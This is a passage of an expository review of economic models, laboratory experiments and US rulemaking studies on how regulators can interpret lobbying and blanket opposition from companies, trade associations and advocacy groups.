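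*Competitive Lobbying for a Legislators Vote* (1997), a comment on that model, found the model's equilibrium analysis incomplete but upheld its main conclusion that legislators often hear from only one of two competing groups, typically the one that starts at a disadvantage. When a regulator is inclined to adopt a rule, the rule's supporters may therefore stay quiet because they expect to win, so a large number of hostile letters is a poor guide to the balance of opinion.

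Penalties can also backfire. With a penalty of 1 added to Rasmusen's example and checks costing 0.2, the regulator needs to check only 35% of objections, instead of 70%, to keep the firm indifferent about bluffing. A fifth of objections are still bluffs, but more of them get through, so the regulator makes 6.5 mistakes in 100 instead of 3. The regulator benefits from the penalty only if it commits in advance to checking 70% of objections, because at that rate even a small penalty makes bluffing unprofitable.

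Penalties also work only if someone can show that a claim is false. This is possible for an estimate of compliance hours, but hardly possible for a prediction that a bill will stifle innovation.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies lies that are possible but costly. The cost may come from random audits, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. Kartik adds this cost to Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model and assumes that it grows faster than the lie does. Senders then almost always overstate their case, and the listener expects this and corrects for it.

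The firm in the cheap-talk example has a bias of 0.1. If overstating its burden reduces its payoff by the square of the overstatement, a firm whose true burden is 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the regulator subtracts the 0.1. An honest claim of 0.5 would hurt the firm, because the regulator would read it as 0.4. Firms with burdens above about 0.86 all claim the maximum because they have no room left to exaggerate, so the regulator cannot tell them apart.

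This is still much more informative than cheap talk, in which the same firm could convey only whether its burden was above or below 0.3. As firms have less to lose by lying, more of them make the maximum claim. If most letters in a docket call a rule ruinous, the reason may therefore be only that firms lose little by exaggerating. An inflated but specific figure can be much more useful if the regulator knows roughly how much firms inflate.

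### Evidence that the regulator can verify

Rasmusen contrasts costly checking with research, including a 1986 paper by Milgrom and Roberts, in which an interested party can prove what it knows at no cost to the listener or keep silent, but cannot lie. Kartik describes the usual result as "unraveling", meaning that the party reveals all its information.

Suppose a rule would cost a firm $10, $20, $30 or $40 million, all equally likely, and audited accounts can prove the amount. If the regulator assumed the average of $25 million whenever a firm disclosed nothing, a firm facing $30 or $40 million would disclose its accounts. The regulator would then infer that a silent firm faced $10 or $20 million, for an average of $15 million, so a firm facing $20 million would disclose as well. Only a firm facing the lowest cost has no reason to disclose, so a complaint without figures becomes evidence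 that the cost is low.

The argument depends on the regulator knowing that the firm has the evidence. Dahm and Porteiro model a lobby that pays for a test that may be inconclusive. The lobby can hide a bad result and claim the test was inconclusive, unless the test is public, as when an outside expert reports every result.

Say a developer opposes a rule that the regulator thinks has a 70% chance of being workable. The developer pays for a study with an 80% chance of settling the matter, and then reports that the study found nothing. If the study was public, the estimate stays at 70%. If it was private, the regulator has to allow for a hidden bad result, and Bayes' rule gives

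$$\frac{0.7}{1-0.8\times 0.3}\approx 0.92$$

An inconclusive private study thus reduces the developer's credibility. But this assumes the regulator knows how thorough the study was. If the regulator thought it had only a 10% chance of settling the question, the same silence would raise the estimate to just 72%. Keeping secret which tests it runs therefore protects a company from suspicion about the results.

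In most versions of Dahm and Porteiro's model, a lobby that provides information prefers the public test. Dahm and Porteiro cite a study sponsored by the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb, which found that a competitor's drug worked better than its own. Medicine has also found a way to make private tests more public. In 2004, the editors of 11 medical journals agreed not to publish studies of clinical trials that hadn't been publicly registered. Registration reveals that a trial exists, so its sponsor can't hide a bad result without arousing suspicion. AI developers could likewise announce their evaluations before running them.

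Verifiable evidence is also the easiest way for a blanket opponent to show which bills it considers worse. If a trade association opposes ten bills but provides audited cost figures for only two, a legislator can infer that the other eight would cost less, as long as the association could have produced similar figures for them.

### Reputation over repeated dealings

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even one with hostile motives has a reason to be accurate for a while. Sobel also describes situations in which such an adviser benefits from using that reputation to mislead.

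Suppose being believed is worth 1 to a firm in each future legislative session, and the firm discounts the future by 10% a session. Its reputation is then worth 9. If the regulator is sure to discover a lie, the firm will lie only when it gains more than 9. A record of candour on minor reporting rules is therefore weaker evidence that the firm is being honest about a bill that threatens its main product. If the regulator has only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the lie, the expected loss falls to 0.9, and lying benefits the firm even on ordinary bills.

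Rasmusen points out that reputation works only if the politician eventually learns whether the lobbyist told the truth, or occasionally checks. Suppose a regulator thinks a group is equally likely to be a candid objector, which opposes only the 30% of rules that are unworkable, or a blanket objector, which opposes every rule. The group objects to an unworkable rule. If the regulator later learns that the rule was unworkable, the chance that the group is candid stays at 50%, since either kind would have objected. If the regulator never learns this, the chance falls to 23%, because blanket objectors object more often. A second unverified objection lowers it to 8%.

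If regulators get no feedback on whether a warning was true, a true warning damages a candid group's reputation as much as a false one. The group can protect its reputation only by objecting less often, which means withholding some true warnings. A blanket opponent has little reputation left to lose, so it has no reason to change.

Successful lobbying often prevents regulators from learning whether the warnings behind it were accurate. If a legislature drops a bill because companies called it ruinous, nobody finds out what compliance would have cost. The regulator can measure the costs only when it adopts a rule despite the warnings, so a group's most influential objections are the least likely to be tested. Safety groups' warnings about rare disasters are also hard to check, since a year without a catastrophe does little to show whether a group exaggerated the risk. Reputation also depends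 on knowing who made a claim, and a company that speaks through a sponsored ally keeps its own name out of the record.

### Shared credibility in trade associations

A trade association's members share one reputation, and any of them can damage it. Suppose a false objection would benefit one member of a 20-member association by 3 units but do 20 units of damage to the association's credibility, or 1 unit per member. The member that asked for the objection gains 2 units overall, and the other 19 lose 1 each. If members take turns asking for such objections, they all end up worse off.

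An association can also end up opposing nearly every rule without anyone bluffing. Suppose each of the 20 members is as selective as the objector in the first example, opposing 90% of unworkable rules and 10% of workable ones, and that they judge independently. If the association opposes whatever any member opposes, it will object to practically every unworkable rule and to 88% of workable ones. An objection from one member would raise the regulator's estimate of the chance that a rule is unworkable from 30% to 79%, but one from the association would raise it only to 33%.

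If the association instead objected only when most of its members did, its objections would almost always be right. A majority of real members would be right less often, because members face similar costs and often read the same analysis. Even so, a regulator could learn a lot by asking how many members oppose a bill and how the association reached its position.

An association can sometimes be more credible than its members. Potters and colleagues also study messages that one party funds and another delivers. The messenger can keep the money for other uses, so the message goes out only if both parties find it worth the cost. Suppose a company would gain 30 from stopping a workable rule and 20 from stopping an unworkable one. Because it gains more from stopping the workable rule, its spending alone could not show the regulator that a rule is unworkable. Its association cares more than the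 company does about standing with the regulator, and would gain 5 from stopping the workable rule and 15 from stopping the unworkable one. If a campaign costs 10, the association will run it only against the unworkable rule. The company knows this, so it does not fund a campaign against the workable one.

That result holds only if the association values its credibility more than the favour of whoever is paying it. Dahm and Porteiro quote political scientists who report that lobbyists do value their credibility, summed up in one case as "credibility comes first". The professional codes that lobbyists and their associations publish tell them never to cheat or misinform, according to Potters and van Winden, but a lobbyist can obey that rule and still oppose every bill.

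## Laboratory experiments on biased advice and false alarms

In the models, a sender whose interests are far enough from the listener's conveys no information, and the listener ignores the message. Economists and political scientists have tested this by paying people to play the games. Senders usually revealed more than the theory predicts, and listeners sometimes believed them so readily that they would have done better to ignore the messages.

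### One biased sender

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender, who reported a number to the listener. The listener chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the computer's number. The sender earned most if the listener's choice was above the computer's number by a fixed amount that both players knew. Five sessions had 28 to 48 students each, and no two students played each other more than once.

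As the theory predicts, messages conveyed less as the bias grew. The correlation between the true number and the message fell from 0.92 at a bias of 0.5 to 0.39 at a bias of 4. But at a bias of 4 the theory predicts pure babbling, and so a correlation of zero. In the main sessions, students played 580 rounds at that bias:

| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Listeners' average choice |
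|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Listeners discounted the high messages, but too little. They earned an average of 65.8 points a round, while a listener who chose 5 every time without reading the message could expect 71.6. Reading the messages could still have helped. For one session of 32 students, Cai and Wang calculate that the best response to the senders' actual behavior would have earned 76.6 points, while believing every message would have earned 58.2. In two further sessions, with milder penalties for a wrong choice, listeners did about as well as if they had ignored the messages.

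In the session with 32 students, ten usually sent a 9 whatever the true number was, much as a blanket opponent objects to every proposed rule. Two usually told the truth, and most of the others fell in between. A 9 therefore carried some information on average, but listeners met a new, anonymous partner every round, so they couldn't tell which kind of sender it came from. A regulator reading signed letters can judge the sender better if it keeps track of who has objected to what.

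Cai and Wang found no clear trend in how much senders revealed or how much listeners earned as players gained experience over 31 rounds. They contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Blume and colleagues, in which senders became more guarded and listeners less gullible. That experiment ran for 60 rounds, and players also saw a summary of how other pairs had fared.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of such experiments. The basic pattern has held up well, with less information getting through as the interests of senders and listeners diverge. But senders tend to add some amount to the truth instead of pooling (sending the same message for different truths), so listeners could learn more than the theory predicts.

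### Paying to send a message

Cai and Wang let senders send messages for free, while Potters and van Winden charged for them. In theory, all senders with a true claim in Potters and van Winden's lobbying game will pay to send a message, along with a quarter of those with a false one. Potters and van Winden ran 15 sessions of ten rounds each, with 142 students and 30 professionals, many of whom were public affairs officers attending conferences in the Netherlands.

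Bluffing was much more common than predicted. Senders with a false claim paid to send a message 54% of the time when the fee was low and 37% of the time when it was three times as high. Senders with a true claim did so a little over 70% of the time at either fee.

Giving way benefited the listener only if more than two thirds of the messages were true. The senders' behaviour implies that about 40% were true at the low fee and 50% at the high one, so listeners should have refused every time. Instead, they gave way after 27% of messages at the low fee and 52% at the high fee. They were right to trust messages more when the fee was higher, but they trusted them too much at both fees.

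The higher fee reduced bluffing by about a third, although in theory it should have made no difference. Students in Potters and van Winden's 1996 experiment had also responded strongly to their own costs and gains. If lobbyists behave the same way, making false objections more expensive would somewhat reduce the number of such objections, even if the fee were too low to stop them entirely.

Senders learned from experience but didn't become more honest. They sent a message 76% of the time when their earlier rounds suggested it would pay, and 46% of the time when those rounds suggested it wouldn't. Over all ten rounds, professionals were 41 percentage points more likely to send a message when their claim was true than when it was false. In the last two rounds, the gap was only 20 points.

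Professionals sent a message more often than students when their claim was true (87% against 70%), but they bluffed just as often and were no better as listeners. Three of the 15 professional senders always lobbied for a true claim and never for a false one, in keeping with their profession's codes against misinforming, compared with only 4% of the students. Those three people account for most of the difference between the groups. The difference is also fragile. *The Performance of Professionals and Students in an Experimental Study* (1996), an earlier paper that appears to cover the same comparison, concluded that the two groups did not differ significantly or systematically.

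Even evidence that nobody can fake helps less than the theory of unraveling suggests. Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that in earlier experiments with verifiable information, senders often withheld bad news and listeners stayed too optimistic about what they hadn't seen. A regulator that treats a company's missing test results as neutral would make the same mistake.

### Competing senders

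Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, tested whether hearing from both sides protects a listener from biased advice. The experiment had 66 senders, who played 24 to 32 rounds in fixed roles. Two senders saw a target between −100 and 100, and each sent a number to a listener, who tried to match the target. One sender wanted the listener to choose a number up to 50 points too low, and the other wanted one up to 50 points too high. Each sender knew only their own exact bias, and the listener knew neither.

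Senders exaggerated more as they gained experience. Of the 42 senders who played 32 rounds, 29 at some point overstated their case by more than 100 points, at least twice the largest bias any of them could have had. In half of Minozzi and Woon's conditions, the instructions called the senders "lobbyists" and the listener "the legislator". These labels made senders put more weight on their own bias at first, but the effect had disappeared by the last round.

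Listeners generally chose a number close to the average of the two messages. Minozzi and Woon consider this the best listeners could do, since they didn't know which sender was exaggerating more. But averaging removes only the exaggeration that the two sides have in common. Suppose the target is 20 and the senders overstate by 10 and 20 points in opposite directions. The messages are 10 and 40, and their average is off by 5. If the senders overstate by 50 and 100 points, the messages are −30 and 120, and the average is off by 25. Listeners therefore did worse as exaggeration grew during the session, even though they discounted the messages sensibly.

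In theory, competing senders with private biases may "jam" each other, each sending a message that cancels out the other's. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found that this kind of equilibrium predicted behaviour poorly. Senders exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. Learning about opponents explained only part of the increase in exaggeration.

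Other experiments also find that competition can do harm. *Trust me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) reports that senders with a competitor lied a great deal and that listeners failed to see through the lies. *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) compared one sender with two opposed senders when misreporting was costly, and found that competition reduced the players' total welfare. Lower total welfare doesn't necessarily mean that the listener learned less, because two senders can also waste more on misreporting than one.

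### Two senders and two issues

Competition worked much better when each sender shared the listener's interest on one issue, as the developer and the safety group did in the example of testing and disclosure rules. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's result with 249 students. Two senders knew the right answer on two issues, and everyone knew the senders' biases. Vespa and Wilson scored the listener's choices from 0%, for a guess without information, to 100%, for the exact truth.

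When each sender was unbiased on one issue, listeners scored 77% on average in the final rounds, and in 58 of 240 cases they picked the exact answer out of 129,600 possibilities. Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that both senders were biased on both issues. In theory, listeners could still have worked out the truth, but their score fell to 56% with a partial rotation and 39% with a full one.

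Much of the loss came from treating the issues separately. Suppose two companies both overstate the cost of a bill, one by much more than the other. Comparing their figures shows which company exaggerates more, and a regulator could use that when the two disagree about another issue. Vespa and Wilson's listeners made no detectable use of such clues. With fully rotated biases, the best use of the messages would have scored 72%, while the best strategy that treated the issues separately would have scored 59%.

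Within a single issue, listeners corrected for the senders' bias fairly well. When both senders leaned the same way, most listeners took the less extreme message and subtracted a fixed number of degrees (the answers were points on a circle). They subtracted slightly too little when the biases were partly rotated (commonly 20 to 30 degrees, when 32 would have been best) and slightly too much when the biases were fully rotated (commonly 40 to 50, when 37 would have been best).

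Senders mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own bias. Vespa and Wilson don't report that the exaggeration grew over the session, but they note that senders facing listeners who averaged could have gained by exaggerating more. Giving listeners ten more rounds of practice made no substantial difference.

The easiest remedy for a regulator may be to change the question. Vespa and Wilson suggest that a policymaker who controls the terms of debate could frame the debate so that each expert is unbiased on one issue. For example, an agency could ask a developer which of two equally strict tests is easier to run, instead of asking whether the developer should have to test at all.

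### False alarms in hazard warnings

The experiments above mostly pair strangers, so they can't show what happens when the same source is wrong again and again. Research on hazard warnings comes closer to testing this. The "cry-wolf effect" is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate had no significant effect on how often participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved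 compliance and decisions.

Outside the laboratory, Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. However, the places and periods compared may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

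People can have good reason to obey warnings that are usually wrong. If salting the roads costs a town $1,000 and an untreated icy night costs it $5,000, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of ice is above 20%, so a warning that is false three times out of four is still worth following. But if the warning comes every night, the town should ignore it and decide from the usual frequency of ice. A regulator likewise has to consider how often a group's warnings are false and what acting on them would cost. This applies to companies predicting ruin and to AI safety groups predicting disaster.

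But a weather forecaster normally gains nothing from a false alarm, while a lobbyist may gain a great deal. People might forgive an honest mistake more easily than a self-serving one. If so, the weather studies would understate how quickly a lobbyist loses credibility.

### How a regulator's position differs

Like the listeners in these games, a regulator reading comments deals with senders who know more and want something different. But in most of the experiments the listener knew the sender's exact bias, which a regulator has to guess. Minozzi and Woon's game was more realistic in this respect because it kept biases private, and its listeners could do little better than average the messages they received.

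Players also learned the truth at the end of each round, but a regulator may never learn it. Since Cai and Wang's listeners did not improve even with immediate feedback, there is little reason to expect regulators to correct their mistakes from experience alone.

Listeners in the laboratory could also ignore a message without giving a reason. In Cai and Wang's 32-person session, 11 students usually chose 5 whatever they heard, which was a better strategy than the average listener's. A US agency can't openly ignore comments this way, and its duty to consider every comment could lead it to give empty objections too much weight or to examine claims that a student would have accepted at a glance.

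Vespa and Wilson's students also played for small stakes, earning between $10 and $40, and had no staff, outside experts or means of checking a claim. An agency has some of each, so it may be less gullible than the students were. But a company with billions of dollars at risk has far more reason to exaggerate than a student does, and can pay professionals to do it well.

The most important limitation for understanding blanket opposition is that experimenters usually change participants' partners between rounds to keep reputations from forming. The results therefore apply best to a regulator dealing with an unfamiliar company. They are a poor guide to how an official treats an opposition letter from a trade association that has already opposed nine other bills.

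## Studies of comments in US rulemaking

Federal dockets record what companies told an agency when a rule could cost them billions, and anyone can compare the proposed rule with the final one. It is much harder to see what officials learned, because changes to a rule are an unreliable sign of it. A company that threatens to sue may get a rule softened without telling the agency anything about the rule's merits. If a company's data instead confirm the agency's own cost estimate, officials may become more confident in the rule but have no reason to change it.

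### Information and threats

Notice-and-comment rulemaking began as a way for agencies to learn about the unintended consequences of their proposals. Some scholars now see it as bargaining, in which commenters implicitly threaten to go to court or to Congress unless the agency gives way. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, tested this view by hand-coding 300 comments from organized interests on 30 rules that six federal agencies wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. They classified 80% of the comments as purely informational. Threats were rare at every agency, and richer organizations made them no more often than poorer ones.

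But Libgober and Rashin count a description of a group's preferences as information, along with technical data. A letter that said only that a bank disliked a rule would therefore count as informational, even if the bank disliked every rule and the agency learned nothing new from the letter. The 80% figure is good evidence that commenters seldom make threats, but it is a poor measure of how often agencies learn something from comments. In the DOCKET dataset, which covers many more agencies and also includes private citizens, specialized knowledge appeared only about a third of the time.

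Libgober and Rashin also looked at organizations that later sued. Almost every lawsuit followed a comment from the organization that brought it, and in all of those cases the organization had made a legal threat. But very few threats led to a lawsuit. An agency therefore learns more from the absence of a threat, which is a sign that a suit is very unlikely, than from a threat.

Commenters can bargain without openly threatening to sue, because officials know which of them can afford lawyers. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the general counsel's office searches comments for litigious language to anticipate lawsuits, according to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*. Holm and Goodwin (2025), of the Center for Progressive Reform, suspect that organized interests send huge comments to fill the record with material for later litigation. A purely factual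 comment can also support a lawsuit, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored the facts. Libgober and Rashin caution that judges may defer more to financial regulators than to other agencies, so their results may not hold for environmental rules.

Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that legal objections succeed least often, which suggests that legal pressure is not the main way to change a rule. Shapiro examined 708 issues that commenters had raised about 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies agreed with 54% of requests to clarify wording, 38% of requests for substantive changes, 29% of economic comments and 14% of legal ones. They wrote their longest answers to the legal objections. One possible explanation is that an agency can protect itself in court by defending a provision better, without giving it up.

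Many financial firms ask regulators to narrow or delay a rule rather than withdraw it. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) gives examples from the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. Zions, a regional bank, questioned whether it should face the same requirements as much larger international firms, and Goldman Sachs wanted an exclusion for credit funds. Other firms asked for delays, and the boldest asked regulators to withdraw a rule altogether, even when Congress had ordered the rule.

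An agency can learn where a rule hurts a firm from the firm's request for an exemption, even if the firm asks for one every time. The agency may learn little about whether the rule is a bad idea. For instance, Visa and Mastercard wanted the Federal Reserve to count American Express and PayPal as debit card networks, so that the same restrictions would apply to their competitors. The Federal Reserve noted the argument in its final rule and decided against it, but officials had learned who stood to gain from each definition.

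### Whose comments change rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the final text of over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of the rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence grew with the share of comments that came from business.

The imbalance was larger in a set of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, found that industry submitted an average of 35 comments per rule, or 81% of the total. Public interest groups averaged 2.4 and commented on fewer than half of the rules. On a typical rule, EPA made changes on about 13 of the 22 significant issues that commenters raised, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule. Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes.

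For these figures, Wagner, Barnes and Peters assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change, because EPA's explanations seldom named the industry commenters. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their student coders often disagreed on some of the measures. The figures also don't show how much EPA learned from industry's comments. An agency might drop a monitoring requirement because a plant manager has shown that the instrument doesn't work, or because it received 35 letters complaining about the requirement, and either way the study would count one weakening change.

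More of the information probably arrived before the comment period. While EPA was still drafting a rule, it had an average of 170 recorded contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and fewer than one with public interest groups. About half of the industry contacts were correspondence that followed EPA's own requests for information. This is partly because the law required EPA to set limits for existing plants at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, which it could hardly do without emissions data from the plants. A company that supplied accurate data at this stage could inform EPA a great deal, but a researcher who compared only the proposed and final rules would not detect the effect. The other industry contacts were informal meetings, calls and letters, in which companies may have supplied facts, applied pressure or both.

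Investors also seem to value early access. Libgober tracked share prices minute by minute when the Federal Reserve announced rules under Dodd-Frank. Firms that had met with the Federal Reserve before a proposal gained more when the proposal came out than their most similar competitors did. Firms that had sent comments did no better after the final rule than similar firms that had not. Libgober considers it plausible but speculative that the meetings caused the gains. Even if they did, share prices can't show whether the firms had supplied better facts or only pressed harder.

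It is hard to infer influence from changes in a rule because agencies rewrite their proposals heavily in any case. Leahey measured this rewriting in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* by looking at individual commands to regulated parties. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used a similar unit and a looser test of survival, and found that nearly half of the 12,243 obligations EPA proposed in 29 rulemakings survived essentially unchanged.

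Fan and Yao then matched about 70,000 comments to these obligations. EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within any one rulemaking, the difference was not distinguishable from zero, so the overall gap may arise because heavily discussed rules change more. Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed, although Fan and Yao probably missed some objections because they recovered only a sample of the comments sent as attachments, which many organizations use. Still, with a revision rate of about 50%, a company that objected to ten obligations would see about five change even if nobody at EPA read its letter, so a blanket opponent could easily look influential in such data.

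Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. EPA revised 62% of the obligations that drew at least one opponent and 68% of those that drew at least one supporter, though many obligations may have drawn both. This suggests that agencies don't decide by counting the comments on each side. In Shapiro's sample, too, agencies were no more likely to agree when several commenters raised the same issue.

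Agencies can also plan their concessions. Shapiro suggests that they may "over-propose", making the first draft of a rule stricter than they want so that they can appear responsive later. If so, a softened final rule is no evidence that officials learned anything or that commenters had any influence. An agency would have most reason to over-propose when it expected opposition to any proposal. Commenters would also lose information, because the proposal would be a less reliable guide to what the agency wants.

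An agency's citation of a comment doesn't show that the comment changed the rule. Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analyzes 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the results, about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that citing a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court while keeping control of the policy. The text of the Administrative Procedure Act is what Levin calls relatively skeletal, but courts and agencies have built on it an elaborate duty to respond to comments.

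Some of the rejected comments may still have been useful, because an official who checks a well-argued objection and finds it wrong learns that the rule doesn't have that problem. Agencies may have cited others only because the commenters looked likely to sue. Love's count can't distinguish between these two kinds of comments.

### One-sided letters to the SEC

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Comments that Count*, come closest to measuring how predictable commenters are. They studied 25 rules on corporate governance that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and completed between 2007 and 2023, and used a language model to classify the stance of more than 6,600 comment letters. A letter counted as pro-management if it favoured less oversight of company managers or more discretion for them. Of the letters from public companies, 96% were pro-management.

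Predictability limits what the regulator can learn from the side a commenter takes. Information theory measures this limit in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that could equally well have gone either way. If a share *p* of a group's letters take one side, then knowing which side a letter takes conveys at most

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Sender | Share of letters that are pro-management | Most that the side taken can convey |
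|---|---|---|
| Public companies | 96.0% | 0.24 bits |
| Individuals | 8.4% | 0.42 bits |
| Institutional investors | 22.9% | 0.78 bits |
| Academics | 28.7% | 0.86 bits |

Individuals were also predictable, but in the opposite direction. The figures are upper limits, because a group can be divided for reasons unrelated to a rule's merits. They also exclude any data and arguments in the letters.

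The 96% share doesn't amount to blanket opposition, because it combines letters from many different companies, and those with no complaint may not have written at all. Du and colleagues found that the companies that wrote tended to have features often associated with weak governance, such as a chief executive who also chaired the board. A letter on management's side may also accept most of a rule and ask the regulator to soften one clause.

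Even so, the companies' letters received 69% more citations in the final rules than letters from academics did. They also led to about one more change in the sender's favor for every three letters, after subtracting changes that went the other way. Accounting for the letters' length and sophistication made little difference. Du and colleagues infer that the SEC probably gave some weight to who was writing, partly because companies can challenge a rule in court. They note that courts have struck down several SEC rules, including one on share repurchases in 2023.

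The companies might instead have had better arguments that the measure of sophistication didn't detect, or that they made in private meetings. Share prices offer a partial check. When the SEC cited a company's pro-management letter in explaining a pro-management change, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market over the three days around the final rule. Shares of other companies that had sent pro-management letters rose by 0.7%. Investors apparently thought the changes served managers at shareholders' expense, which would be surprising if the letters had mainly helped the SEC protect shareholders. But a fall in the share price can't show what SEC staff believed, and a letter that was right about a rule's administrative costs might still have led to a change that investors disliked.

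### The evidence that commenters supply

Tran and colleagues report that the 115 former EPA regulators surveyed by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. EPA similarly advises commenters to describe their assumptions, supply data and suggest substitute wording. A blanket opponent could describe its assumptions and supply data without changing its position, but suggesting substitute wording would imply that some version of the rule is acceptable. One weakness of such surveys is that few former officials would admit to having been swayed by the prestige of the law firm that submitted a comment.

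Checking whether an agency used new research is one way to get closer to what it learned. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) compared the text of comments on a major EPA rule with the research cited in the agency's regulatory impact analysis, its formal assessment of the rule's effects. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on changes in the research cited. Such changes are better evidence that the agency learned something than a change in the rule would be, though an agency can also add a study to its references to satisfy a powerful critic. Comparing texts can't show whether EPA changed its estimates because of the new research.

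Much of the evidence that opponents supply is weak. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) examined the sources cited in comments to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) tobacco center. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, opponents of the FDA's tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or that had conflicts of interest. In *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) traced 74 pieces of evidence that four tobacco companies had cited in opposing plain cigarette packaging in Britain, and judged the quality to be poor.

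Weak evidence may still be true, and a company may be the only party with a reason to pay for a study of its costs. But the sponsor may have hidden an unwelcome result, as in Dahm and Porteiro's model. A regulator that knows who paid can at least ask what other studies the sponsor ran.

When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed stricter limits on silica dust in 2013, it asked people who submitted scientific or technical studies to disclose their funding and financial ties. Such disclosure helps most with studies the agency can't replicate, since it can check a published dataset regardless of who paid for it. But answering was voluntary, and OSHA had to consider the studies either way. OSHA could have treated a missing answer as a sign of awkward funding, because commenters with unobjectionable funding have a reason to disclose it, though some people leave questions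 blank through carelessness. A funding disclosure also covers only the study attached to a comment, not whether the commenter has ever supported a rule or whether someone else is paying for the comment itself.

### Measuring blanket opposition

None of these researchers set out to measure blanket opposition, and it would be difficult to do with their data because most of them start from a set of rules and collect the comments on each. To measure blanket opposition, they would need to start from an organization and follow it through every proposal that affects it, including those it didn't comment on. Researchers can't tell from a docket whether a silent company accepted a rule or never noticed it.

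Another obstacle is that the federal comment portal removes organization names from the bulk data Fan and Yao used, so they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organization or an individual had sent it. Their method does show how to record positions in enough detail. For each obligation a comment addressed, a language model labeled whether the commenter supported it, opposed it or suggested a modification, and these labels agreed well with those of human readers. With reliable names, researchers could use the same method to find out whether a trade association objects to everything in a bill or only to the audit clause.

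The record would also have to be long. An organization that accepts one proposal in five at random would still oppose ten in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). It takes 14 straight objections to bring that chance below 5%. For an organization that accepts one proposal in 20, it takes 59, which is more than most AI companies have had the chance to make.

Even 59 objections would not show whether the organization's opposition was informative, because all 59 proposals might have been bad. The researcher would need an independent judgment of each proposal, such as its measured cost after it took effect or a panel's assessment of its wording. The researcher could then compare how often the organization opposed good rules with how often it opposed bad ones. These are the two rates in the Bayes' rule example, and no study described here estimates them for any commenter.

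Finding out whether officials had learned anything would be harder still. A researcher could ask agency staff for their cost and risk estimates before and after they read the comments. To test whether officials discount habitual opponents, the researcher could show the same objection to two sets of officials, under the letterhead of a group that had opposed the last 14 proposals for one set and of a group that had supported half of them for the other. If both sets revised their estimates equally, they would be ignoring the sender's record.

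## Hidden sponsors and mass comment campaigns

An official can discount a habitual opponent's letter only if the opponent's name is on it. A company whose objections no longer carry weight therefore has a strong reason to get someone else to make them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) cites a leaked 2010 email about defending Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. A Monsanto executive wrote in the email that the key was to keep the company in the background to avoid harming the information's credibility.

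In the earlier example, a company objects to all 100 proposals, 30 of which are unworkable. The regulator may also hear from a nonprofit that it knows to be selective, whose objection normally raises the estimated chance that a rule is unworkable from 30% to 79%. If the company secretly pays the nonprofit to object to all 100 too, a regulator who suspects nothing drops every rule and makes 70 mistakes, compared with 30 if it had ignored both letters. The nonprofit would lose its reputation for being selective if it objected to 100 rules in a row, but the company needs its help only with the few rules the company minds most.

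A regulator that suspects hidden sponsors is harder to mislead, but it also gives less weight to honest groups. If a third of such nonprofits repeat a sponsor's view and the regulator can't tell which, an objection from any of them raises its estimate only to 50%.

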